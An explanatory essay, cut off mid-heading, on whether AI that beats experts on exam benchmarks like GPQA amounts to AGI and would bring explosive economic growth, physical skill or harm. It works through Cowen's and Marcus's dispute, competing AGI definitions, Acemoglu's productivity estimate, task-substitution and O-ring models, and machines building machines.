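# Whether AI that passes expert-level question tests would bring rapid economic growth or physical competence

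## What the claim says about expert tests, AGI and 40 percent growth

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Researchers have never agreed on how wide that range must be or how to test for it. A common test is an exam in which a system answers hard questions written by specialists, and examiners count how many replies match the known answers. By 2025 the best language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce their own, were beating human specialists on some of these exams. Several economists and executives have since announced that AGI has arrived.

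If so, the lack of effects needs explaining. One possible explanation is that nobody should have expected them, because a system can answer expert questions as well as experts do, and so deserve the name AGI, without being able to dribble a basketball, raise a country's output by 40 percent a year, or cause harm.

The claim combines three separate claims, about dribbling, growth and harm, and evidence for one gives little support to the others. Dribbling requires controlling a body in real time, and an afternoon's test of a robot on a court would settle whether AI can do it. Growth depends on what millions of firms and households do with a system after its release, and it appears in national statistics only after a delay. Harm depends heavily on who uses the system and what they give it access to. "Cause harm" could also mean either that a system is able to do damage or that it has already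 done some.

Taken strictly, the words "need not" mean only that passing an exam does not guarantee the rest, and a single counterexample is enough to prove that. Today's models are already a counterexample for growth, because they pass the exams and no large economy is growing at anything near 40 percent. Hardly anyone disputes this. The disagreement is over the forecast that systems of this kind, and their successors, will go on for years without producing these effects.

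### Tyler Cowen's posts and Gary Marcus's reply

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, comes closest to this position. In his March 2024 post *Claude 3 Opus and AGI*, he wrote that Anthropic's new language model probably couldn't dribble a basketball "with smarts", so its intelligence wasn't general. He partly agreed with the possible objection that dribbling is not the kind of intelligence that matters, but pointed out that it begs the question, since somebody has to decide which abilities count before calling the collection general. He thought that, leaving God aside, no intelligence is ever general, and he advised dropping the word from the argument.

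Cowen used the basketball example to show that "general" is a poor standard, whereas in the claim it is a reason not to require physical skill of AGI. The two uses are compatible only for someone who no longer takes the "general" in AGI seriously, which is roughly the position Cowen took next. In the same post he offered a historical definition, under which a system is AGI if people in 2019 would have thought it was. He believed they would have thought so of Claude 3 Opus, and that in that sense AGI already existed, though he then took this back in a mock conclusion on the ground that people in 2019 were easily impressed. He thought so few people agreed with him because those who expect AGI to bring doom will not admit it has arrived while there is no sign of doom, and because the sceptics have spent years disparaging the technology.

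Thirteen months later OpenAI released o3, a model that works through problems in steps and can search the web. In Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, Cowen wrote, "I think it is AGI, seriously." His test was to ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter one had expected AGI to be. He added that AGI, on any definition, is "not much of a social event per se", because people will take a long time to learn to use it properly, and he did not expect securities prices to move much. Marginal Revolution's follow-up, *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), gave examples of his questions, such as why Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying, why early paintings by David Burliuk sell for more than late ones, and how Trump's trade policy will affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He wrote that human experts do badly on these by comparison. He conceded that the model could still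 get simple questions wrong, and he did not mind if others did not call it AGI.

None of the three posts contains a growth figure, so the one-sentence claim that combines basketball, 40 percent and harm should not be attributed to Cowen. He is certainly pessimistic about speed, though. In an interview, Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen*, he put the gain to yearly growth at about half a percentage point.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of claims like these, replied within a day in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*. He complained that Cowen had given no argument. He said Cowen had ignored the people who coined the term (Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss) and the classic definition, which is roughly that AGI can do anything cognitive that a human can. He also said Cowen had not explained why o3 counted as AGI when earlier models had not. Marcus also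 cited a test by Colin Fraser, another sceptic, in which o3 added fairly large whole numbers correctly only about 87 percent of the time, a task that many ordinary programs do perfectly.

Marcus is right that "I know it when I see it" is not a definition, and o3's addition errors count against calling it general. But these objections only address whether o3 is AGI. They don't challenge Cowen's other statement, that AGI is not much of a social event, and a model that adds badly is if anything less likely to transform an economy. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took a position between Marcus's and Cowen's. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, Mollick called o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 "Jagged AGI", meaning that they are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often takes a human expert to find out where they work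 well.

The same dispute resumed in September 2026 over a stronger model. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus questioned whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Marcus also complained that Huang had supplied "no evidence and no definitions", words repeated in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester. That paper also criticized Marcus for helping to write a definition of AGI and then moving the debate to ten requirements from a bet of his, several of which look more like superintelligence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was vaguer than Huang. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable" to feel that its era had begun.

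### What an expert-level question test measures

Testing machines by question and answer goes back to 1950, when Alan Turing proposed that a machine should try to pass for a person in typed conversation. He liked the method because it could cover almost any area of human activity. For decades people considered the Turing test nearly impossible to pass. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a study in which people chatted for five minutes with a human and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then guessed which was which. They picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. Few observers concluded that AGI had arrived, and attention moved to harder questions.

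One of the two exams that come up constantly is GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People who held or were working towards doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry wrote four-option multiple-choice questions in their own fields. Another specialist in the field tried each question, the writer revised it in response, and a second specialist then tried it. Skilled people from other fields also tried the questions, with unrestricted web access. They spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34 percent right, against 65 percent for the specialists. GPQA Diamond, the strictest subset, contains 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most people from other fields got wrong.

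The score is the share of correct answers, and blind guessing would get 25 percent. Each question counts for half a percentage point. At scores around 90 percent, chance can easily move a result by two points in either direction, so small gaps between models mean little. People with doctorates whom OpenAI tested on the Diamond set in 2024 scored about 70 percent. Google reported 91.9 percent for its Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

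The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Its final version has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly a thousand contributors. Most questions call for a short exact answer, such as a number or a name, which a second language model checks against the answer key. The rest are multiple choice. Before human reviewers saw a question, the organisers tried it on the leading models and discarded it if the models could answer. This selection partly explains why even the best models scored below 10 percent at first. By November 2025 Google was reporting 37.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro without web search or other tools. Both Gemini figures are almost a year old, and stronger models, including Astra, have appeared since, so the figures are best taken as a minimum for what the best models can now score.

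Expert test questions supply all the necessary information and have one answer that somebody already knows. A high score therefore does not show whether an AI can work out what the problem is, remember what a client said months earlier, or deal with the consequences of a wrong answer. Success on hard questions does not guarantee success on easy ones either. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* gives the example of models that handled doctoral-level science but failed to count the r's in "strawberry". José Hernández-Orallo, who studies the evaluation of AI, told the magazine that developers make such gaps hard to understand, because many publish one accuracy figure per test without showing which kinds of question the model got wrong. That breakdown is most of what an employer needs to know, because a system that fails on 8 percent of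 questions at random needs different supervision from one that always fails on the same topic.

Cowen's own questions, such as one about the electrifying quality of Bolaño's prose, have no answer key. They test a kind of judgment that GPQA cannot, but other readers have no way to check the mark he gave.

### What growth of 40 percent a year would mean

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. Real GDP is adjusted for inflation, so it rises only when the country produces more or better things. Because GDP counts things at their prices, a free chatbot answer that saves someone an evening adds almost nothing to it, however much the person valued the answer. A large benefit could therefore raise GDP only modestly. Even so, a break in how an economy works should show up in its growth rate, and the computer scientists Arvind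 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the growth rate as a good proxy for that reason in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil.

Growth compounds, so an economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* is (1 + *g*)^*n* times its starting size after *n* years and doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Real growth per year | Years to double | Output after ten years (today = 1) |
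|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 40% | 2.1 | 28.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 |

The first row is close to what forecasters expect of the American economy over the next few years. Over the past century, total US output grew faster, by a little over 3 percent a year, because the population was also growing; output per person grew by about 2 percent a year. Economists who write about AI often call growth of 30 percent a year or more "explosive", and the definition in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate on AI and growth, also requires that pace to last at least a decade. An economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the United States, adds $0.6 trillion in a year at 2 percent growth. At 40 percent, it would add $12 trillion in the first year and almost $17 trillion in the second.

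This differs from a one-off gain of 40 percent. If AI took ten years to make the economy 40 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, the gain would equal seventeen years of growth at 2 percent and be among the largest economic events in living memory. But the growth rate during that decade would rise only from 2 percent to about 5.5 percent, and then fall back. The growth part of the claim would therefore still be true, even with such a large effect.

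Output equals hours worked times output per hour. Human working hours can't grow by much, so for output to grow by 40 percent a year, output per hour would have to rise by nearly 40 percent every year. Part of that rise could come from giving each worker more capital, such as machines and buildings. The rest would have to come from total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. In the usual textbook formula, output is TFP × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3). If labour stays flat and capital grows by 40 percent a year alongside output, TFP must still grow by a factor of 1.4^(2/3), or about 25 percent a year. For output growth of 2 percent, the same calculation gives TFP growth of about 1.3 percent. Forty percent is therefore a very demanding threshold, and an AI system could matter a great deal even if the growth it produced fell far short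 of it.

### How the choice of definition settles part of the argument

Some older ideas of AGI contradict the part of the claim about basketball. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* mentions two. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. A later proposal, the "coffee test", requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Both ideas make physical competence part of what AGI means, so an AI that passes exams but has no body would not qualify.

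If AGI is instead defined as a high score on expert-level questions, a system can qualify without being physically competent or making anyone richer. The claim is then true by definition, so we learn nothing about the world from it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition, which requires an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception, from a long-standing psychological theory of human intelligence, measures them with adapted versions of tests that psychologists give to people, and weights each at 10 percent. Because the weights are equal, outstanding knowledge can earn a model at most 10 points, and a complete failure to store new long-term memories loses it 10. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57, with long-term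 memory storage as a critical weakness. Marcus is among the paper's many signatories, so he does have a definition to set against Cowen's. All ten abilities are cognitive, so a model could score 100 percent without a body, and the scoring doesn't measure economic output or damage. The definition therefore leaves open whether AGI would bring growth or harm, as it should if evidence is to decide the question.

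OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI is different in kind. It refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which no exam result can establish. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and call it a category error to test for AGI in this sense in a laboratory, because the definition describes the state of the world and not a property of the system. For example, society will not let an AI run large experiments on people by its own authority, so the AI cannot do a medical researcher's job, whatever it knows. They also grant that a system which did outperform all humans at most valuable work "would be unquestionably impactful". Under OpenAI's definition, then, part of the claim fails. Once an AGI in this sense is actually doing the work, it must have a large economic effect, because that effect is part of what makes it AGI.

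OpenAI's wording, though, does not include the 40 percent figure or basketball. Whether "most" valuable work includes much manual work depends on whether one counts wages, hours or tasks, and OpenAI does not specify which to count or when. The date matters because jobs change. More than half of England's workers once farmed, and machines now do most of what they did, but people don't describe tractors as outperforming humans at most valuable work, because workers moved to other jobs and "most work" now includes those jobs.

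Some definitions of AGI include a number. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, lists $100 billion in profits, from a reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, and world economic growth of 10 percent a year, from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. By Nadella's definition, AI that leaves growth at 3 percent is not AGI, but AI that raises it to 10 percent is, even if growth never reaches 40 percent. Huang has also used a commercial measure. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said AGI by this standard had already been achieved, and added that the standard did not require the company to stay that valuable.

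Exam skill alone doesn't show whether an AI system would cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks people set it, from power, which is what it can change in the world around it. They observe that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, begins his definition of "powerful AI" with capabilities such as proving unsolved theorems, then adds things like ordering materials and directing experiments, which are permissions that people grant. Including such permissions in the definition of AGI makes it dangerous more or less by definition.

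The strongest case against the growth part comes from taking "general" literally. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reports that people most often use AGI to mean an AI more generally capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and he thinks no system is there yet. He sees a good reason to set the threshold at the human level. An AI with narrower abilities than a person is a tool that makes workers more productive, while an AI that can do almost everything a person can is more like an additional worker, and could also do the research that improves AI. The economist Cunningham (2026) estimates that if AI labour and human labour are truly interchangeable, GDP roughly doubles every year, well past 40 percent growth. He considers several objections. Governments might impose a ban, but the rewards for evading it would be immense. Humans might already be close to the limits of intelligence,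 as the AI researcher François Chollet believes, but Cunningham's estimate depends on the number of workers, not their brilliance. If some task that only people can do remains and limits growth, then on his assumptions the two kinds of labour were never interchangeable, and the world does not have AGI yet.

Cunningham and Cowen disagree less than this suggests. In the Sana Labs interview, the host suggested that Cowen was assuming a human bottleneck in every part of the economy, and Cowen agreed. Cunningham would say that an economy with such a bottleneck does not yet have AGI, while Cowen says that AGI came in April 2025 and that the bottleneck is why so little happened. They could both be describing the same economy. Even if they used "AGI" in the same way, they would still disagree about how much a few slow human tasks can limit total output while everything around them gets cheap, and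 about how long people will keep doing those tasks.

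## How much output rises when some tasks become cheap

Economists usually approach that disagreement with a task model, in which a product, or the output of a whole economy, results from many separate tasks that a person or a machine can do. A bakery, for example, mixes dough, runs ovens, serves customers and keeps accounts. AI lowers the cost of some tasks but not others, and economists calculate the resulting rise in TFP, which is how much more the same workers and equipment can produce.

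### Hulten's rule and Acemoglu's estimate

For small changes in cost, the calculation is a single multiplication. Suppose the bakery spends $100 a day, $10 of it on bookkeeping, and new software makes bookkeeping a fifth cheaper. The same bread now costs $98 to make, so the old budget buys about 2 percent more bread. Economists call this Hulten's rule, after Charles Hulten, who showed in 1978 that it holds for a whole competitive economy:

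TFP gain ≈ affected tasks' share of total costs × average saving on those tasks

The bakery would probably also change how it works, for instance by keeping fuller accounts once they are cheaper. The rule ignores such changes, which is reasonable when the saving is small. A well-run firm has already moved money between tasks until the last dollar spent on each earns the same, so moving a few more dollars would gain it almost nothing.

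In the formula, a model's improvement from 60 to 90 percent on the GPQA exam raises output only if it lets firms use AI for more tasks or save more on each one.

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated how much AI would add to American TFP over ten years. This is the best-known attempt to put numbers into the rule. He took his numbers from other people's research and had to apply some of them beyond what that research had measured.

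Acemoglu based his estimate of the share of work that AI can affect on a study by Eloundou and colleagues. They had GPT-4 go through the 19,265 tasks in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation does, and judge how much of each task AI could take on, including with software that nobody had built yet. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of its activities. He then grouped the tasks into occupations, weighted the occupations by their total wages, and estimated that AI could affect 20 percent of the economy's work.

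AI can often do a task, but only at a price no firm would pay. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of exposed computer vision tasks, which involve interpreting images, within ten years. Acemoglu applied that percentage to all exposed tasks, including writing and analysis. The tasks that firms could profitably automate then account for 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent, of GDP.

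Acemoglu estimated the saving in labour costs by averaging the results of two studies. Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to office workers for writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, and they took 40 percent less time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-service staff resolved requests about 14 percent faster with an AI assistant. The average is a 27 percent saving on labour, which makes up 53.5 percent of costs in the industries concerned, so total costs fall by 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 percent.

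Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives 0.0066, so AI raises TFP by 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.066 percent a year, although the paper prints 0.064. GDP would rise somewhat more, because firms invest more when productivity improves. Acemoglu estimates that GDP would rise by 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the decade if capital grows in proportion to TFP. If firms respond as they did to earlier automation, he puts the rise at up to 1.56 percent, which an economy growing at 40 percent a year would add in about seventeen days.

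He suspects even these figures are too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn because success is easy to recognise, and a lot of work isn't like that. He guesses that at most 73 percent of the exposed tasks are easy in this sense and that AI saves about a quarter as much on the others. The TFP gain then drops to 0.53 percent and the GDP gain to 0.90 percent.

Acemoglu's April 2024 draft put the TFP gain from AI at 0.71 percent over the whole decade, not per year. Cowen pointed this out in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and added that he would have found a rise of 0.71 percentage points plausible. He seems to have meant yearly growth, which would make his number ten times Acemoglu's but still a small fraction of 40 percent.

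### Where the estimate could be too low

The 23 percent is the least reliable number. Acemoglu admits that applying it to tasks other than vision is "not an innocuous step" and says he had no other source. Automating visual inspection may require a firm to pay for a system built around its own products, whereas a firm that already subscribes to a chatbot can try it on a new task for almost nothing. The profitable share of language tasks is therefore probably higher.

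If AI were profitable to use in 100 percent of the exposed tasks, the TFP gain would be 0.20 × 0.144, or 2.9 percent. If AI also removed all the labour cost of those tasks instead of 27 percent, the gain would be 0.20 × 0.535, or 10.7 percent. That is sixteen times Acemoglu's answer but still only about 1 percent a year. AI would have to affect far more than a fifth of the work for this formula to give anywhere near explosive growth.

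*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) simulated workers doing their tasks with a chatbot's help. It estimated that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47 percent of American occupations. This figure isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's 20 percent, because it counts occupations without weighting them by wages and because simulated workers may waste less time than real ones, but it suggests that his share is already too low. The paper also found low use of Anthropic's Claude for 79 percent of the tasks where it predicted large savings, so most of the potential savings were not yet affecting output.

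Acemoglu treats technical progress mostly as a fall in prices. He estimates that if the cost of computer vision fell by 10 percent a year, the profitable share would rise from 23 to 30 percent and the TFP gain would rise to about 0.9 percent. He gets nearly the same result by including a third experiment, in which programmers using GitHub's Copilot finished a job 55.8 percent faster. Neither change adds any tasks to the 20 percent. The writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, which is several generations old. Keeping their savings fixed in a ten-year forecast means assuming that later models will hardly help more.

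Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) by the Stanford growth economists Jones and Tonetti. That is about ten times Acemoglu's figure and close to the one Cowen found plausible.

Acemoglu deliberately leaves out some effects, including new kinds of work that AI could create. He agrees that these could raise productivity more than the savings he counts. But he expects some of the new work to be harmful, such as deepfakes, manipulative advertising and cyberattacks, and GDP includes the money people make from it. In a study of social media that he uses, $53 of monthly revenue per user came with a $19 loss of welfare. At that ratio, AI could appear to raise GDP by 2 percent while leaving people 0.72 percent worse off. He calls this calculation very speculative.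 It is a good reason not to treat GDP as a measure of welfare, but it isn't evidence against a large rise in GDP.

He also leaves out faster scientific research, because he thinks advances large enough to matter are unlikely within ten years. Much of the case for explosive growth depends on such advances and on the extra capital that a richer economy can build. Hulten's rule accounts for neither, because it only adds up one set of cost savings.

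### When the savings are large

The rule is also inaccurate when a task becomes ten times cheaper, or free, because firms then greatly change their mix of tasks. How much they gain depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, they need the tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At σ = 1, they increase their use of the cheaper task just enough to keep its share of spending constant.

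The usual formula assumes that σ is the same at every price, and its name, the constant-elasticity production function, comes from that assumption. With *r* = (σ − 1)/σ, it is

*Y* = (*s*₁ × *x*₁^*r* + *s*₂ × *x*₂^*r* + …)^(1/*r*)

Here *Y* is output and *x*₁ is the amount of the first task, both as multiples of today's levels, and *s*₁ is that task's share of costs today. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *x*₁^*s*₁ × *x*₂^*s*₂ × ….

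Suppose AI makes free the tasks that account for 30 percent of costs, and σ = 0.5. Then *r* is −1, and output is 1/(0.3/*x*₁ + 0.7/*x*₂). Firms can now do as much of the first group of tasks as they like, so *x*₁ becomes very large and 0.3/*x*₁ falls to almost zero. If people do the same amount of the other tasks as before, *x*₂ stays at 1 and output rises to 1/0.7, or 1.43 times today's level. That gain equals about one year of 40 percent growth, or ten years of 3.6 percent growth.

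But this leaves the people who used to do the automated tasks with nothing to do. If they move to the remaining tasks and are as good at them as the people already there, those tasks get 1/0.7 times as much labour, so *x*₂ also rises to 1.43. Output is then 1.43 × 1.43, or 2.04, times today's level. Jones and Tonetti generalise this result. If machines do a share β of the tasks in unlimited amounts and all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ)).

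The table gives the same calculation for other cases, with total labour and capital unchanged. The figures in brackets are yearly growth if the gain takes ten years to arrive.

| Tasks with 30% of costs become | Elasticity σ | Output if workers stay in their tasks | Output if workers move freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 0.3 | 1.17 (1.5%) | 1.66 (5.2%) |
| free | 0.5 | 1.43 (3.6%) | 2.04 (7.4%) |
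| ten times cheaper | 0.3 | 1.16 (1.5%) | 1.48 (4.0%) |
| ten times cheaper | 0.5 | 1.37 (3.2%) | 1.58 (4.7%) |
| ten times cheaper | 1 | 2.00 (7.2%) | 2.00 (7.2%) |

Workers take time to change occupations, so the first few years would probably look more like the "stay" column and later years more like the "move" column. At σ = 1 the two columns are the same, because spending on each group of tasks doesn't change and workers have no reason to move.

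Hulten's rule gives a gain of 27 percent for a tenfold fall in cost (30 percent of costs times a 90 percent saving). With σ = 0.5 and workers who move, the gain is 58 percent. So the rule can greatly underestimate the gains from large changes, and critics of Acemoglu who expect AI to do whole tasks for almost nothing are right to distrust it.

Even so, each gain in the table is a one-time increase, and growth then falls back unless AI takes over more tasks. Ten years of 40 percent growth would multiply output by almost 29. For output to grow that much with σ = 0.5 and perfectly mobile workers, tasks that make up 81 percent of today's costs would have to become free during the decade. With σ = 0.3, the share would be 91 percent.

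Whether that sounds absurd depends on how fast one expects AI to spread from task to task. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who had heard Charles Jones speak, forecast growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), because he expected automation to come earlier than Jones allows. That view is compatible with a low elasticity.

### Why cheap things shrink as a share of the economy

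In the row where some tasks become ten times cheaper and σ is 0.5, those tasks fall from 30 percent of costs to 12 percent if workers move freely. Everything AI hasn't touched makes up the other 88 percent. Economists call this Baumol's effect, after William Baumol, who noticed in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it ever did. So as factories became more productive and wages rose, live music became more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

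Because of Baumol's effect, each further improvement raises output by less. The first tenfold fall in cost raises output by 58 percent, a second on the same tasks raises it by another 19 percent, and a third by another 6 percent. Making AI better and cheaper at what it already does well therefore soon adds little to output, even when tests of those tasks show a large improvement.

Computers have followed this pattern so far. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power had grown enormously. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that an ordinary desk now has 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, "but you and I are not 100 million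 times more productive".

By Jones and Tonetti's accounting, productivity rose because machines spread to new tasks. They calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking over any more tasks, the United States would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023. The calculation requires a history of which tasks machines took over and when. They got theirs from ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic, so the 87 percent is a rough figure.

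### The O-ring argument

In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production, the quality of a product is the quality of every step multiplied together, so one bad step can spoil any number of good ones. Kremer named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart in 1986. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives everyday examples, including a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

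Suppose a job has ten steps and a worker gets each one right 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the whole job comes out right about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). The same arithmetic applies to a model that scores 90 percent on an exam and then has to get ten such answers right in a row. If a perfect AI does nine of the steps and a person does the tenth, the success rate rises to 90 percent, and it can rise further only if the tenth step becomes more reliable.

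The example also gives some reason for optimism, because improving a step helps more when the other steps are reliable. Perfecting a step that succeeds 90 percent of the time raises the overall success rate by 4 percentage points if the other nine also succeed 90 percent of the time, and by 10 points if they are perfect. So as AI takes over more steps, a firm will pay more to fix those that remain, whether with better machines or better people.

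Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, extend Kremer's theory to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among the steps. When a machine takes over one step, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better, much as the free movement of labour raised output from 1.43 to 2.04 in the earlier example. Partial automation can raise wages because the remaining human steps become more valuable. Most measures of exposure to AI average over individual tasks, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such measures will overstate how many workers AI displaces if the tasks depend on one another. They also find that firms may have to automate several steps together or none at all, so adoption can come in jumps even when the technology improves smoothly.

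Some evidence suggests that the arrangement of steps matters in practice. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found that people tend to hand AI consecutive steps, and that AI does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered. AI could therefore save very different amounts in two jobs with the same share of exposed tasks, a difference that Acemoglu's average of 20 percent can't reflect.

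In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) applies the idea of weak links to the whole economy. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, he points out, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth won't speed up much until AI has taken over the vast majority of such links. He also thinks weak links could make the dangers arrive sooner, because someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link, for instance by hacking the financial system. If he is right, AI could cause serious harm well before it brings rapid growth.

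Physical work is an obvious candidate for a lasting bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a bottleneck as a task for which unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of the task done or the value of one more unit of it. The paper assumes, rather than shows, that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. If they are, an AI that can answer expert questions but can't handle objects will still leave growth dependent on robots or people to do the physical work.

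### What economists know about the elasticity

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to weak links, which economists regard as a serious limit on growth. Economists have mostly measured the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, rather than the strength of these links. Jones and Tonetti list estimates of 0.3 (an average from a review of many studies by Gechert and colleagues), 0.4 to 0.5 (Young), and 0.5 to 0.7 (Oberfield and Raval).

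They argue that the elasticity between tasks, σ, must be lower than any of these. When wages rise, a firm can cut back on the tasks its workers do, and it can also give some of those tasks to machines. The measured elasticity includes both responses, while σ includes only the change in the mix of tasks. They therefore use 0.3 in their own calculations.

The argument is reasonable within its model, but it extrapolates a long way from estimates based on past changes in wages and the cost of capital. Few of those changes resembled a whole class of mental work becoming ten times cheaper. The estimates also don't measure substitution between particular tasks, such as how far a hospital could make up for a shortage of nurses with better diagnosis. Firms usually find more ways to substitute when they have ten years to redesign their work than when they have one.

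To measure σ directly, researchers would need a task that AI made cheaper at a known date. They would also need records, from before and after that date, of the quantity, quality and cost of that task and of firms' other tasks. If legal research became ten times cheaper and σ were 0.5, law firms would do about three times as much of it relative to their other work, and relative spending on it would fall by about two thirds. If σ were 1, they would do ten times as much and relative spending would stay the same. If σ were 2, they would do a hundred times as much, relative spending would rise tenfold, and weak links among those tasks would hardly limit output.

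The records would also have to cover more than single firms, because customers can switch to products that use more of the cheap task even if no firm changes its methods. Total spending on AI is a poor substitute for such data. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows that when tasks complement one another, the spread of automation to new tasks can outweigh Baumol's effect and raise capital's share of income. Rising spending on AI could therefore mean that σ is high, or only that firms are using AI for more tasks. Researchers have to follow the same tasks over time to tell which.

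## Models in which automation raises the growth rate itself

When AI makes some tasks cheap, output rises to a higher level and growth then returns to its old rate. For an economy to grow by 40 percent every year, each gain has to help produce the next. Economists have described two ways this could happen. Machines could replace the workers who build machines, so that a country could add labour as easily as it now adds trucks. Or machines could do research, and the discoveries could lead to better machines. In a review of the literature, the economists Trammell and Korinek write that capital can "self-replicate" in the first case and "self-improve" in the second.

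### Machines that build machines

In the textbook formula for output, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 26 percent, just as a firm with two drivers gains little from a third truck. So saving alone can't keep an economy growing fast for long. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which summarizes a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes labour as probably the only important input that can't easily grow as fast as the economy.

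If machines can do all the work, a firm that buys a truck can buy the driver too. Doubling the capital then doubles output, and growth depends on how much of that output people reinvest:

growth rate = saving rate × (yearly output ÷ capital) − depreciation

Suppose people save 30 percent of output and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. Yearly output today is about a third of the value of the capital stock, so growth is 0.30 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 5 percent. That would be a historic boom for the United States. Growth of 40 percent would require yearly output of (0.40 + 0.05) / 0.30, or 1.5 times the capital stock. Saving more can't close the gap, since even an economy that reinvested all its output would grow by only 28 percent.

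The economy would also need a different mix of capital, because much of today's stock is houses, shops and offices, which don't produce more capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an online essay from 2026, estimates how fast an economy made up largely of construction, machinery and metals could grow. It uses US government tables for 398 industries, which record what each industry buys from the others and how much equipment it needs. With free labour, current factory hours and all output reinvested, the economy would double in 1.1 years. If factories run day and night, and the estimate includes the costs of robots, computing, poorer mineral deposits, cleaner energy and construction delays, doubling takes 1.2 years. If people also consume as much as a standard model of saving suggests, it takes 2.2 years, which means growth of 38 percent a year.

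That is almost exactly the growth rate in the claim, with no inventions beyond those that replace workers. But it requires robots that can do any physical job a person can, at $30,000 each. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. The essay calls their shortcomings "straightforwardly solvable" once AI is advanced enough, and the result depends on that assumption. An AI that answers expert questions might design a steel mill, but this loop also needs robots that can build it. Even with such robots, the United States would take several years to shift from services and consumer goods to heavy industry.

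### AI that does research

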